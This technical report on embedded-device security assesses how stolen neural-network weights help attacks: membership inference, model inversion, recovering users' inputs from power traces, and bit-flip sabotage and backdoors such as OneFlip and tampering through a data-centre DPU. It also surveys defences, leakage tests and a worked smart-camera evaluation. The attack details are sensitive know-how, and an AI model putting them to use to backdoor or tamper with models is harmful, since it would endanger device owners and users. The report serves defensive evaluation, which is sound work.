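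An evaluator can measure what theft would add for a particular product by designing two adversarial patches of the same size, one with the real parameters and one with a surrogate model trained on the product's outputs, and showing both to the product's own camera. If the patches succeed equally often, protecting the parameters won't stop this attack.

Other sensors can be harder to influence than a camera. The seller of a worn machine might want the vibration sensor to show green during an inspection, but he would have to add precisely shaped vibrations to a running machine. If he could feed numbers directly into the microcontroller, he could replay a recording of a healthy machine without needing the parameters or an adversarial input.

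## Work out what they add to attacks on private data and on the running model

Stolen parameters can also help an attacker who doesn't need adversarial inputs. The attacker may want to learn whether a certain person's record was in the training data, what the people in that data looked like, or what a user is feeding into the device. They may also want to change the running model's weights. Each of these attacks has a version that works without theft, so an evaluator has to estimate how much less effective that version is.

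### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. It does harm when being in the data reveals something private. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. The vibration sensor from earlier sections was trained on recordings of bearings, so its evaluator can skip this attack.

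The attack exploits the fact that a model usually fits its training records better than other records. For a classifier, a common measure of the fit is

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct answer)

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.70 gives 0.36. A low loss alone proves little, because some records are easy for any model. The attacker therefore compares the loss with a threshold for that particular record:

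guess "member" if loss(x) < threshold(x)

The attacker can set the threshold by training several models of his own on similar data without the record. If their average loss on the record is 0.30 and the victim model's loss is 0.01, the record was probably in the victim's training data. If their average is 0.02, a loss of 0.01 is almost no evidence that it was.

This attack needs the record, its correct label and the model's score, but not the parameters. According to *LeakBoost* (2026), white-box attackers, who also see the parameters and gradients, typically get stronger signals. Researchers disagree about whether those signals add anything in principle.

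Under the assumptions *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) makes about how training distributes the parameters, the best possible membership inference attack depends on the model only through the loss, so an attacker who knows the loss gains nothing by stealing the parameters. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue that this doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of records. They show that the best attack on a model trained this way requires the parameters, and they propose an attack that uses them, the Inverse Hessian Attack.

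The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves when the parameters change. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.25. Two records have the same loss, but record A has a gradient of 1 for the first parameter and record B has a gradient of 1 for the second. Dividing each gradient by the curvature gives 0.25 for A and 4 for B, so adding B to the training data would have shifted the model about 16 times as far as adding A. An attacker who sees only the losses can't tell the two records apart, but the Inverse Hessian Attack uses this kind of calculation for all parameters together.

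A thief would have trouble using this attack because it needs the Hessian of the training loss, which depends on the training records. The stolen parameters don't include those records, so the thief would have to estimate the Hessian from similar data. An auditor working for the model's owner has the records, and Suri and colleagues consider auditors as well as attackers.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, but it examines only black-box attacks. It bases that judgement on earlier theory about the loss rather than a new measurement, and Suri and colleagues dispute theory of this type. Having the parameters probably gives an attacker a small advantage. None of these papers tested an attack that uses an imperfect stolen copy of a network with rounded parameters.

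For an embedded model, it matters more whether the attacker sees a score or only a decision. The theoretical black-box attacker knows the loss, but a camera that only opens a door doesn't reveal it. With a stolen copy, the thief can compute the loss for as many records as he likes. Theft makes the attack on such a device faster and more convenient, but he could get similar information without it by adding noise to a record and counting how often the device changes its answer, or by recovering the scores from the chip's emissions, as Coqueret and Sentieys did.

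The copy also has to be better than one made for other purposes. When Coqueret and colleagues copied a shortened MobileNet, they trained a substitute for the last layer, which calculates the final scores. The copy's scores therefore partly reflect the thief's training instead of the owner's. The problem is worse for a thief who recovers a few early layers and trains the rest on his own pictures, because his copy will fit those pictures unusually well.

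Even a successful attack wrongly flags many people when few of those tested are in the training data. Suppose a thief tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the data. If the attack detects 60 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it flags 60 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 11 per cent of those flagged are in the data. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, so an evaluator should ask how many people in the training data an attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms.

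### Model inversion

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has. In model inversion, the attacker has only a label, such as a person's name, and tries to reconstruct a typical input for it. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used model inversion to produce recognisable faces from a face-recognition model (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*).

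The attacker follows the gradient as he would for an adversarial input, but he can start from a blank picture and change it by any amount. The alarm score in the previous section was 0.5 × a − 0.3 × b + 0.8 × c − 0.35. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the highest score is 0.95, at a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. This input reveals which features raise the score, but it may not resemble any training record. In a deep network, the highest-scoring picture often looks like static.

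Later attacks therefore add a generator, a second network trained on public pictures of faces, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker adjusts these numbers until the victim model classifies the face as the target person. The results are harder to judge because the generator would produce a realistic face even without any information from the victim model. A fair test compares the result with real photographs of the person and also checks how close the generator gets without using the victim model.

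An attacker who has the parameters can calculate each step exactly, while one who doesn't can probe the model with queries instead. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses only the label the model returns. It tries many small variations of the current face, checks which ones the model still assigns to the target person, and moves away from the others. As the face gets further from the boundary with other people, the attack tries larger variations. The paper reports results comparable to those of a white-box attack.

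Theft therefore mainly reduces the number of times the attacker must run the model on the victim's device, as it does for adversarial inputs. If we assume that reconstructing one face takes 100,000 runs, an attacker without a stolen copy would need less than three hours on a device that runs the model ten times a second. A copy would help him more if the device ran the model slowly, limited users to a few attempts, or accepted only live scenes from its camera.

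Many embedded models contain little private data for a thief to reconstruct. A typical picture for the class "cat", for example, reveals nothing about anyone. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face commonly uses a general network that turns any face into a list of numbers, and stores the owner's list separately. The network's parameters are the same in every phone, so they contain no information about that owner. The thief would also need the stored list, and could then search for a face that produces it. Inversion is a serious concern mainly when the classes are people, or small groups of people, whose pictures the manufacturer used for training.

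### Recovering a user's inputs

An attack on inputs threatens the device's users, whose data was never used in training. A wearable medical sensor, for instance, may process a reading on the device and transmit only a warning. An attacker who knows the weights can try to work out the reading from the chip's emissions.

This attack uses the known weights to recover a secret input, which reverses the correlation power analysis that recovers weights. The attacker usually can't repeat the run, because the user presents that input only once. But a single run multiplies each input value by many weights, one for each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network, so one trace can provide enough comparisons to recover the input.

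Suppose the secret value is 6 and the first four neurons multiply it by 3, 5, 7 and 11. If the chip's power draw follows the number of bits set to 1, the attacker can test each possible value against the four multiplications.

| Guess | Products | Bits set to 1 | Correlation without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15, 25, 35, 55 | 4, 3, 3, 5 | −0.82 |
| 6 | 18, 30, 42, 66 | 2, 4, 3, 2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 21, 35, 49, 77 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | −0.52 |

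Guesses of 3 and 12 would tie with 6, and the attacker would again have to use the running sums to tell them apart. A pixel has only 256 possible values, so he can test them all. In the CIFAR10 network from the first section, the first hidden layer has 256 neurons, which gives him 256 known multiplications for every input value.

Batina and colleagues, known mainly for recovering weights, also used this approach to recover inputs, and tested it on images of handwritten digits. They attacked the network's initial layers and needed one measurement per input. They say an attacker who knows the network can recover every input run through it.

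Maji and colleagues review several related attacks, including one that recovered handwritten digits from the power draw of an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip and another that used the running time of floating-point operations. They object that the attack on the accelerator assumed complete knowledge of the first layer's parameters, which an attacker doesn't always have. Parameter theft would supply them, and the attacker would need to steal only the first layer, which is also the easiest to steal. He could extract it from a unit he had bought and then measure the user's unit.

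The measurement is the harder part. The attacker has to record the user's own device while it is in use, usually with a probe close to the chip, whereas the other attacks on private data need only a copy of the model. The signal also has to be clear enough that a single recording is sufficient. That may be realistic on a microcontroller, but probably not on the much noisier graphics processors that Horvath and colleagues attacked. Handwritten digits are also an easy target, because they are mostly black and white and a reader can recognise one even if many pixels are wrong. Much smaller errors may make a medical reading meaningless.

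An attacker without the parameters could record on an open device what each input value looks like when the chip loads it, as Coqueret and Sentieys did for scores. An attacker with software control of the user's device can read the camera or sensor directly. Stealing the first layer helps an attacker who can get near the user's device but can't log in to it or prepare on an open one.

### Choosing which bit to flip

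Stolen parameters can also help an attacker tamper with the model itself. As in the safe-error attack, the top bit of a weight matters most. Flipping it turns an 8-bit weight of +5 (00000101) into −123 (10000101), whereas flipping the last bit only turns it into 4.

Even a large change to a weight can have almost no effect on the model's answers if the weight's input is zero for most pictures or if its neuron rarely influences them. The attacker has to find a weight that does affect the answers, in a network that may have millions of weights.

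Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* how much the choice of bits matters. Their program uses the parameters and a small batch of sample inputs to calculate how strongly the loss depends on each stored bit. It tries the most promising flips in each layer, keeps the one that does the most damage, and repeats the search on the damaged network. For an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, 13 flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced it by less than 1 per cent.

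Most of the damage in the planned attack came from choosing the right weights, which requires knowing the parameters, and not from targeting the top bits, which requires knowing only the number format. One bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips hit 12 or 13 top bits on average. That is about as many as the total number of flips in the planned attack, yet the model still worked after the random flips.

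A surrogate model can replace stolen parameters for crafting adversarial inputs, but not for choosing which bits to flip in the running model. Two networks trained separately on the same pictures may make similar mistakes, but their neurons will be in a different order, so a list of harmful bits for one doesn't apply to the other. Even a functionally equivalent copy made through queries may have its neurons in the wrong order. A copy measured weight by weight on the chip keeps the original order, but the attacker still has to learn where each weight sits in memory.

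An attacker who has his own unit and can flip single bits could search for harmful flips by trial and error. Like the safe-error attack, this search would take weeks even for the CIFAR10 network, and it becomes impractical for larger networks. It also fails if the attacker needs a combination of flips that each do little damage alone.

As with the bit errors in the Wi-Fi attack, floating-point weights are more fragile. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies any ordinary weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536, and one number that large can outweigh all the others in a calculation. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes how GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, altered the exponent of a single weight. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that one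 flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

For sabotage of this kind, an attacker probably needs to know little more than the number format and roughly where the weights are, because flipping the top exponent bit can do serious damage in a great many of them. An owner will soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong, though in a car or other machine that may be too late to prevent harm.

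A backdoor is harder to notice. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Constantin (2025), in *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip*, reports that researchers at George Mason University created a backdoor by changing a single bit in a full-precision model, using a technique they call OneFlip.

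A simplified example shows how flipping one bit can be enough. Suppose a neuron near the end of the network contributes to the score for "authorised" with a weight of 0.0625, and flipping one of the weight's middle exponent bits raises it to 1. For ordinary pictures, the neuron's output is about 0.1, so the flip raises its contribution from about 0.006 to 0.1, which rarely changes the decision. The attacker then designs a sticker that raises the neuron's output to 20. With the flip, the sticker adds 20 to the score instead of 1.25, and this can outweigh all the other evidence.

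This attacker has to pick a weight that ordinary inputs barely use, then calculate a trigger that activates its neuron. Both steps depend on detailed knowledge of the network, so random flips and trial and error are poor substitutes. The same plan works on every unit until the manufacturer replaces the model, but the attacker has to flip the bit in each one.

As with DeepSteal, most cameras and sensors are less exposed to Rowhammer than a shared server. Flipping bits with a laser requires opening the product. Someone who gains control of the startup process, as the Berlin researchers did with Tesla's Autopilot computer, may be able to install a different model instead of planning individual bit flips.

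### Altered weights in a data centre

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated tampering by an attacker with much broader access to memory. Garland (2026) says in the company's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that the demonstration was done jointly with Nvidia and showed that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection for such infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

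A CNN report carried by Scripps News describes two cases. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and vastly increased the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on a less visible possibility, that a small change could make a model favour insecure patterns when it writes software.

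The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers inside the server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and security tasks from the main processor. The other is the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory without going through its operating system. In a related talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presented a way to bypass the startup checks of Nvidia's BlueField 3 DPU and attack the host server's memory from there.

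Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the research but played down its novelty. A spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and judged them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. These judgements are compatible because a known method can still work on a badly configured server.

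None of these accounts mentions an earlier theft of the weights, and the method doesn't seem to require one. An attacker who can change the memory through the DPU can also read it, so he can copy the model, work out the changes elsewhere and return to make them. He could skip the copying if the victim runs a public model. He needs to understand the model before he alters it, because a random change would be more likely to damage its answers in general than to shift its answers about Taiwan. The attack takes less than a minute, which also suggests that the researchers had prepared the changes in advance.

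A Rowhammer attacker, by contrast, can flip a few bits but can't simply read the victim's memory. He has to get the parameters some other way, so a separate theft is more useful to him.

### Which attacks depend most on theft

The following table lists the four attacks from most to least dependent on stolen parameters. The order assumes that the model is private and the attacker can't already read the device's memory.

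| Attack | Parameters that help | Ways to manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering by flipping a few chosen bits | Most of the weights, with their positions in memory | Trial and error on a small network; crude sabotage of floating-point weights |
| Recovering a user's inputs | The first layer | Recordings from an open device |
| Model inversion | The whole network, or a close copy | Many queries, even with labels alone |
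| Membership inference | A copy with accurate scores | Queries, or scores recovered from the chip |

Tampering comes first because a surrogate doesn't help the attacker find the bits to change. Input recovery could arguably share first place, since the version that Batina and colleagues demonstrated doesn't work without the first layer's parameters. It ranks lower because the attacker needs only that small part of the network and may be able to use measurements on an open device instead. Model inversion ranks above membership inference because it needs many gradient steps for each face, whereas membership inference needs little more than a score for each record.

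This order doesn't reflect how much harm each attack does. A hospital may fear membership inference more than any other attack listed, but keeping the parameters secret would do little to protect its patients if the device still answers unlimited queries with detailed scores. For a door lock that recognises faces, a single hidden backdoor could be worse than exposing every training picture, and keeping the parameters secret would make that backdoor much harder to plan.

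## Choose protections for each gain and test them

Some protections make the parameters harder to recover, and others make them less useful once recovered. A manufacturer usually needs both, because an attacker who can't read or measure the parameters may still use queries or a surrogate model.

### Making the parameters harder to recover

Locking the debugging port adds the least overhead, and microcontrollers have built-in safeguards for this, as Huckelberry and colleagues note. It adds no running time, although the manufacturer may then find it harder to diagnose returned units. Encrypting external memory adds more overhead because the chip has to decrypt the weights each time it fetches them. If it runs the 1.25-megabyte CIFAR10 network ten times a second, it has to decrypt 12.5 megabytes a second. Many very small devices also have no trusted execution environment to hold the decrypted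 weights.

Constant-time code takes the same amount of time whatever numbers it processes. Maji and colleagues wrote a constant-time version of floating-point multiplication by giving all the weights in a layer the same power of two. For example, they store 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² as 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the chip can treat almost like whole numbers. Each weight then takes up 3 bytes instead of 4. The new code ran slower on the 8-bit ATmega328P but much faster on the ARM Cortex-M0+, probably because that chip can multiply 32-bit integers in hardware.

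Operations that take the same time can still draw different amounts of power. When Maji and colleagues applied correlation analysis to their constant-time multiplication, they recovered the sign and size of a weight. Constant-time ReLU, which they also proposed to prevent timing leaks, did not stop the later side-channel attack by Coqueret and colleagues.

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. Suppose a chip counts from 0 to 255 and then wraps around to 0, and the secret weight is 45. The chip draws a random number, 200, and stores the weight as 200 and 101, which add up to 301, or 45 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 3, it multiplies each share separately and gets 88 and 47 after wrapping, which add up to the correct product, 135. The chip draws a new random number for every run, so an attacker who measures the power it uses while handling one share learns nothing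 about the weight.

ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the total, and neither share contains that sign. Designers therefore add special circuits, which use more time, chip area or energy.

| Protection | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time multiplication and addition | ATmega328P | 25% more cycles |
| Constant-time multiplication and addition | ARM Cortex-M0+ | 73% fewer cycles |
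| Hiding the timing of activation functions | A layer of 4,096 neurons | 2.8% to 11% overhead |
| Masking part of a network | Reprogrammable chip | 2.8 times the running time, 2.3 times the area |
| Masking a whole network | Reprogrammable chip | 3.5% more running time, 5.9 times the area |
| Masking with a "threshold implementation" | Hardware design | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy |

The figures for partial masking come from *MaskedNet* (2019), which also reports that 200 traces were enough to attack the unprotected design. The same team masked a whole network in *BoMaNet* (2020). Both designs run binarised networks, whose weights take only two values, so the overhead of masking an 8-bit network may be different. The threshold implementation comes from a review of earlier work in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023). *Side-Channel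 Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) gives the overhead for activation functions. It also describes a masked design that used modular arithmetic, the wrapping arithmetic in the example above, to match the approximate speed of earlier masked designs with 34 to 43 per cent fewer circuit elements.

The effect of such an overhead depends on the product. If a battery-powered sensor uses a fifth of its energy on the neural network, multiplying that energy by 5.5 raises the sensor's total consumption by 90 per cent. A battery that lasted 12 months would then last a little over six.

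Masking is also vulnerable to an attacker who measures both shares and combines the measurements, though this generally takes more traces. Horvath and colleagues point out that such "higher-order" attacks are an established way to defeat masking in cryptography.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run. If a neuron has 784 inputs, the chip uses a particular weight at a particular moment in only one run out of 784 on average, so an attacker mostly measures other weights. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), shuffling needs less randomness than masking and is easier to build, but designers can prove the security of masking mathematically. The paper recommends both for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. In larger ones, the parallel calculations already produce noise that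 hinders an attacker, and they leave fewer steps to shuffle. Shuffling doesn't hide how long an activation function takes, so designers also need to use constant-time code.

Horváth and colleagues list two protections that change the hardware. Dual-rail logic uses two complementary wires for each bit, so about the same amount of switching occurs whatever the bit's value. Shielding weakens the electromagnetic signal, but a thief who owns the device may be able to remove the shielding.

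New protections can fail quickly. One randomly skips less important weights. The year after it was published, *Double Strike* recovered 96 per cent of the important weights it targeted despite this protection.

### Making stolen parameters less useful

A manufacturer can train several versions of a model and install them on different units. An adversarial input made using one version may then fail on another, and a list of harmful bits to flip almost certainly will. Using several versions doesn't protect against a competitor, who can sell whichever version he steals. Most of the extra work is in training and testing each version.

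A cheaper variant protects only against tampering. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change a network's outputs, so the manufacturer could give every unit the same model with its neurons in a different order. An attacker who had planned bit flips on his own unit then wouldn't know where to find the same weights in the target. This reasoning rests on the mathematics of the network, and this report cites no published test of it. Reordering would not stop an attacker who extracts the weights from the target itself.

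Replacing the model regularly helps if extraction takes longer than the interval between versions. It works best against attackers who need the current parameters, such as someone planning bit flips. Adversarial inputs may still work if the new model resembles the old one. Sending a 1.25-megabyte model to 100,000 devices requires transferring 125 gigabytes per update. Updates also give attackers a new route, which Huckelberry and colleagues rate 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than side-channel measurement. The device should therefore accept only encrypted updates with a valid signature.

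Training for robustness means adding adversarial inputs to the training data with their correct labels. In the alarm example, an attacker who knew the weights had to change each input by just over 0.075. If training produced a model with the same score but weights half as large, the attacker would have to change each input by just over 0.15. This protection works even against an attacker who has stolen every parameter. It doesn't slow the model on the device, but training with ten-step attacks takes about 11 times as long, and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

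An equivalent for private data is differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the parameters. It also continues to protect people after a theft, but again it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

The manufacturer can also keep part of the model on a server. In the small CIFAR10 classifier that Qaiss and colleagues attacked, the last two layers contain 263,424 of about 550,000 weights. If a server ran those layers, the device would send it 2,048 numbers per picture, or about 2 kilobytes at 8 bits each. Nearly half of the weights would then be out of reach of any probe, and the server could limit the number of queries. But the product would need a connection to work, and it would send information about the user's picture to the server.

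### Matching protections to gains

The following table assumes that each protection works as intended. Two of the measures, integrity checks and the ownership marks discussed earlier, don't keep the parameters secret. In integrity checks, the device regularly compares a fingerprint of its stored weights with the correct one.

| Protection | Working copy | Adversarial inputs | Private data | Tampering |
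|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked ports, encrypted memory | Blocks direct reading | Blocks direct reading, but not surrogates | Blocks direct reading, but not queries | Makes planning harder |
| Masking, shuffling, constant-time code | Makes measurement harder | Makes measurement harder, but doesn't affect surrogates | Can also protect users' inputs | Makes planning harder, but doesn't prevent bit flips |
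| Different models on different devices | No effect | Some inputs fail on other units | No effect on the stolen version | Plans fail on other units |
| Regular replacement | Leaves the thief with an old copy | Some inputs stop working | No effect on the stolen version | Plans expire |
| Training for robustness | No effect | Helps even after a theft | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
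| Differentially private training | No effect | Not designed for this | Protects training data even after a theft | No effect |
| Part of the model on a server | Copy is incomplete | Attacker must guess part of the gradient | Hides the final scores, but sends user data to the server | Protects only the server's part |
| Ownership mark | Can help prove copying | No effect | No effect | No effect |
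| Integrity check | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects changed weights |

An ownership mark doesn't protect against adversarial inputs, because a fraudster doesn't sell the copy or show it to anyone. A manufacturer worried mainly about fraud should spend the money on robustness, which doesn't help against competitors.

### Testing for leakage

Published attacks are a poor guide to how secure a protected product is. In the general threat model that Horváth and colleagues drew from the attacks they surveyed, the device has no countermeasures. The evaluator therefore has to test the product with its protections switched on.

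Leakage assessment checks whether the chip's signal depends on its data at all, before anyone tries to recover a weight. The usual method, Test Vector Leakage Assessment, compares two groups of traces. In one group a chosen value stays fixed, and in the other it changes at random. For each moment in the trace, the evaluator calculates

t = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / √(variance of A / n + variance of B / n)

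where n is the number of traces in each group. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the evaluator concludes that the chip leaks at that moment. Without any leak, this happens by chance about 7 times in a million.

Suppose the signal varies with a standard deviation of 10 units and a leak shifts its mean by 0.5. With 5,000 traces per group, t is 2.5 and the device passes, but with 25,000 per group, t is 5.6 and the same device fails. A pass therefore means little unless the report includes the number of traces, which should be at least the number a realistic attacker could collect.

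The result also depends on which value the evaluator varies. If the evaluator varies the input, a high t may only show that the chip leaks the input while loading it. Varying a weight while keeping the input fixed tests whether the chip leaks the weight, which is what a parameter thief needs. Horvath and colleagues ran both tests on a graphics processor. A manufacturer can easily do so too, because it can load test weights onto its own device.

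The t-test can also miss a leak because it compares only means. If the signal is always 5 in one group and alternates between 4 and 6 in the other, both means are 5 and t is about zero. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose using the Anderson-Darling test as well. It sorts the measurements from both groups into one list and checks whether the groups are evenly mixed. In this example they are not, because the constant group fills the middle of the list and the alternating group fills the two ends.

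They tried both tests on a shuffled neuron with 784 inputs, running on an ARM Cortex-M4, with 25,000 traces per group. In one comparison, t stayed within the limits at all 108,300 moments, while the Anderson-Darling test exceeded its own threshold at three. This alone is not strong evidence of a leak, because at 7 false alarms per million moments, a chip that doesn't leak would produce 0.7 on average in a comparison of this length.

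Mikulec and colleagues then used the two most prominent moments from each test to attack one weight. With the moments from the Anderson-Darling test and up to 50,000 traces, they identified the weight's exponent, which shows that its size lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. The moments from the t-test gave a worse result. However, the researchers assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left only about 14 possible exponents, so a blind guess had about a 1 in 14 chance of being right. The experiment is a reason not to rely on the t-test alone, but it falls far short of defeating shuffling for a whole network. There were also signs of leakage in code compiled with optimisation, whereas several earlier attacks on microcontrollers targeted code compiled without it.

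Failing a leakage test doesn't prove that an attacker can steal the model. Maji and colleagues' constant-time ReLU exceeded the test's threshold after little more than 25 measurements, which shows that positive and negative totals are easy to tell apart. An attacker would still have to work out the weights from that difference.

### Attempting a full recovery

The evaluator should have specialists try to steal the model. Qaiss and colleagues recommend that such tests cover all layers, including the deep ones, and let the attacker's errors carry forward from one layer to the next. The device should run the trained model on realistic inputs, using the firmware that customers will receive.

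Shortcuts in testing can make an attack look stronger than it is. If testers supply the correct earlier weights when attacking each new one, mistakes in the first layer can't cause errors in the second. The simulated attack by Qaiss and colleagues recovered far fewer weights once they removed this help and switched to a trained model and real images.

Other shortcuts make a device look safer than it is. The same simulations showed that an attack gets less far into a network with random weights than into a trained one, so a manufacturer who tested only random weights might wrongly conclude that the trained network's deep layers were safe. Testing with random pictures can mislead in the same way.

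Testing a single weight isn't enough, because a weight's position affects which values it can be confused with. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, noise makes the first weight of a filter hard to distinguish from its double or its half, while rounding makes later weights hard to distinguish from the values closest to them. An evaluator who can't make a full attempt should at least test weights from different positions and layers.

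Testers can still save time by accepting help from the manufacturer, as long as the evaluator reports it. They could begin with the source code, an unlocked device and a signal that marks the start of each run. If they fail even with this help, a thief without it will probably fail too. If they succeed, they can repeat the attack with less help to find out which obstacles would stop a real thief.

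Before the attempt starts, the evaluator should also fix the budget and define success for each gain, such as a minimum task accuracy for a competitor's copy.

### An example: a smart camera at a staff entrance

A hypothetical $200 camera unlocks an office door when it recognises an employee. It matches faces with a public network, but the manufacturer trained its own liveness model to reject photographs and masks, and spent $400,000 recording attempts to fool it. The liveness model has about 550,000 8-bit weights and runs ten times a second on a microcontroller. All the product details, test results and costs in this example are assumed.

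**Actors and gains.** A competitor wants to save the $400,000, and a burglar wants a mask of an employee's face that opens the door. The training data is less of a concern, because the model's only classes are "live" and "fake" and everyone in the recordings was a paid volunteer. If the wire to the lock runs through the camera, a burglar who opens the case can unlock the door more easily than by tampering with the model's weights, so the manufacturer moves the lock's control unit indoors.

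**Access.** Both attackers can buy as many cameras as they need and replace the image sensor with a circuit that sends pictures they choose. The evaluator assumes the attackers know the model's architecture.

**Easy routes.** The debugging port is locked, but the evaluator finds that the camera downloads its model unencrypted. Anybody who records an update gets every weight within minutes, so masking or shuffling would waste money at this stage. The manufacturer encrypts and signs the updates.

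**Measurement.** Estimates based on published results for the time a thief would need range from hours to many months. In simulations with moderate noise, correlation analysis copied a floating-point network of this size using 200,000 to 400,000 traces, which the camera would produce in 6 to 11 hours. Coqueret and colleagues' method, at the rate they needed for MobileNet and with 13 traces per reading, would take about 21 months. Neither figure comes from an 8-bit network, so the evaluator has to test the camera itself.

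After 3,000 traces, the leakage test shows that the measurements clearly depend on the weights. Two specialists then spend six weeks on a full attack and recover the first three of eight layers before errors become too frequent. If the layers are the same sizes as in the small CIFAR10 classifier, these three contain only about 5 per cent of the weights. The manufacturer adds shuffling, which slows the camera from ten pictures a second to eight. In a second attempt with the same budget, the specialists recover only scattered weights in the first layer.

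At the salaries and equipment prices assumed for the bearing sensor, a competitor would spend about $115,000 on six weeks of work to steal a few weights, and would still have to make most of the recordings.

To test the burglar's attack, the evaluator prints 100 masks designed with the real parameters and 100 designed with a surrogate model. Twelve of the first group and 11 of the second pass the check, so keeping the parameters secret hardly helps against this attack. The manufacturer retrains the model for robustness and adds a depth sensor. After these changes, one mask in each group of 100 passes.

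A burglar can still buy a camera and test masks at home. If each mask independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 will pass. A mask that passes will probably work on every camera running the same model, so the manufacturer could reduce the risk by installing different versions of the model on different cameras.

| Gain | Remaining risk | What could change the rating |
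|---|---|---|
| Working copy | Low | Published tools for this microcontroller |
| Adversarial inputs | Medium | Different model versions, a better depth sensor |
| Private data | Low | Training on customers' own recordings |
| Tampering | Low to medium | A way to install unsigned models |

The evaluator can then use the time, equipment and help that the specialists needed to calculate an attack-potential rating.

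### Guidance and law

NIST AI 100-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in 2025, is a voluntary guide to attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists model extraction as a privacy attack and a possible step towards stronger attacks that require knowledge of the parameters. Evaluators can use it as a common vocabulary, but it does not set criteria that a chip must meet to pass an evaluation.

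MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is also voluntary. It describes the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems and links them to countermeasures. One countermeasure is for developers to consider running a model on a server, because installing it on devices gives attackers more access. An evaluator can use the catalogue to check an assessment for missing attack routes, such as stolen developer accounts.

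Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and only once its duties for them apply. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, security measures must also prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data or pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Parameter theft fits best under attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe masking, shuffling or any particular leakage test, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice of protections and tests by the product's risks.

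Whether the Act would treat the smart camera as high-risk depends on how it recognises people. The Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The camera could therefore fall into this category if it picks employees out of a crowd without their involvement, but not if it only checks the face of someone who has just presented a staff card.
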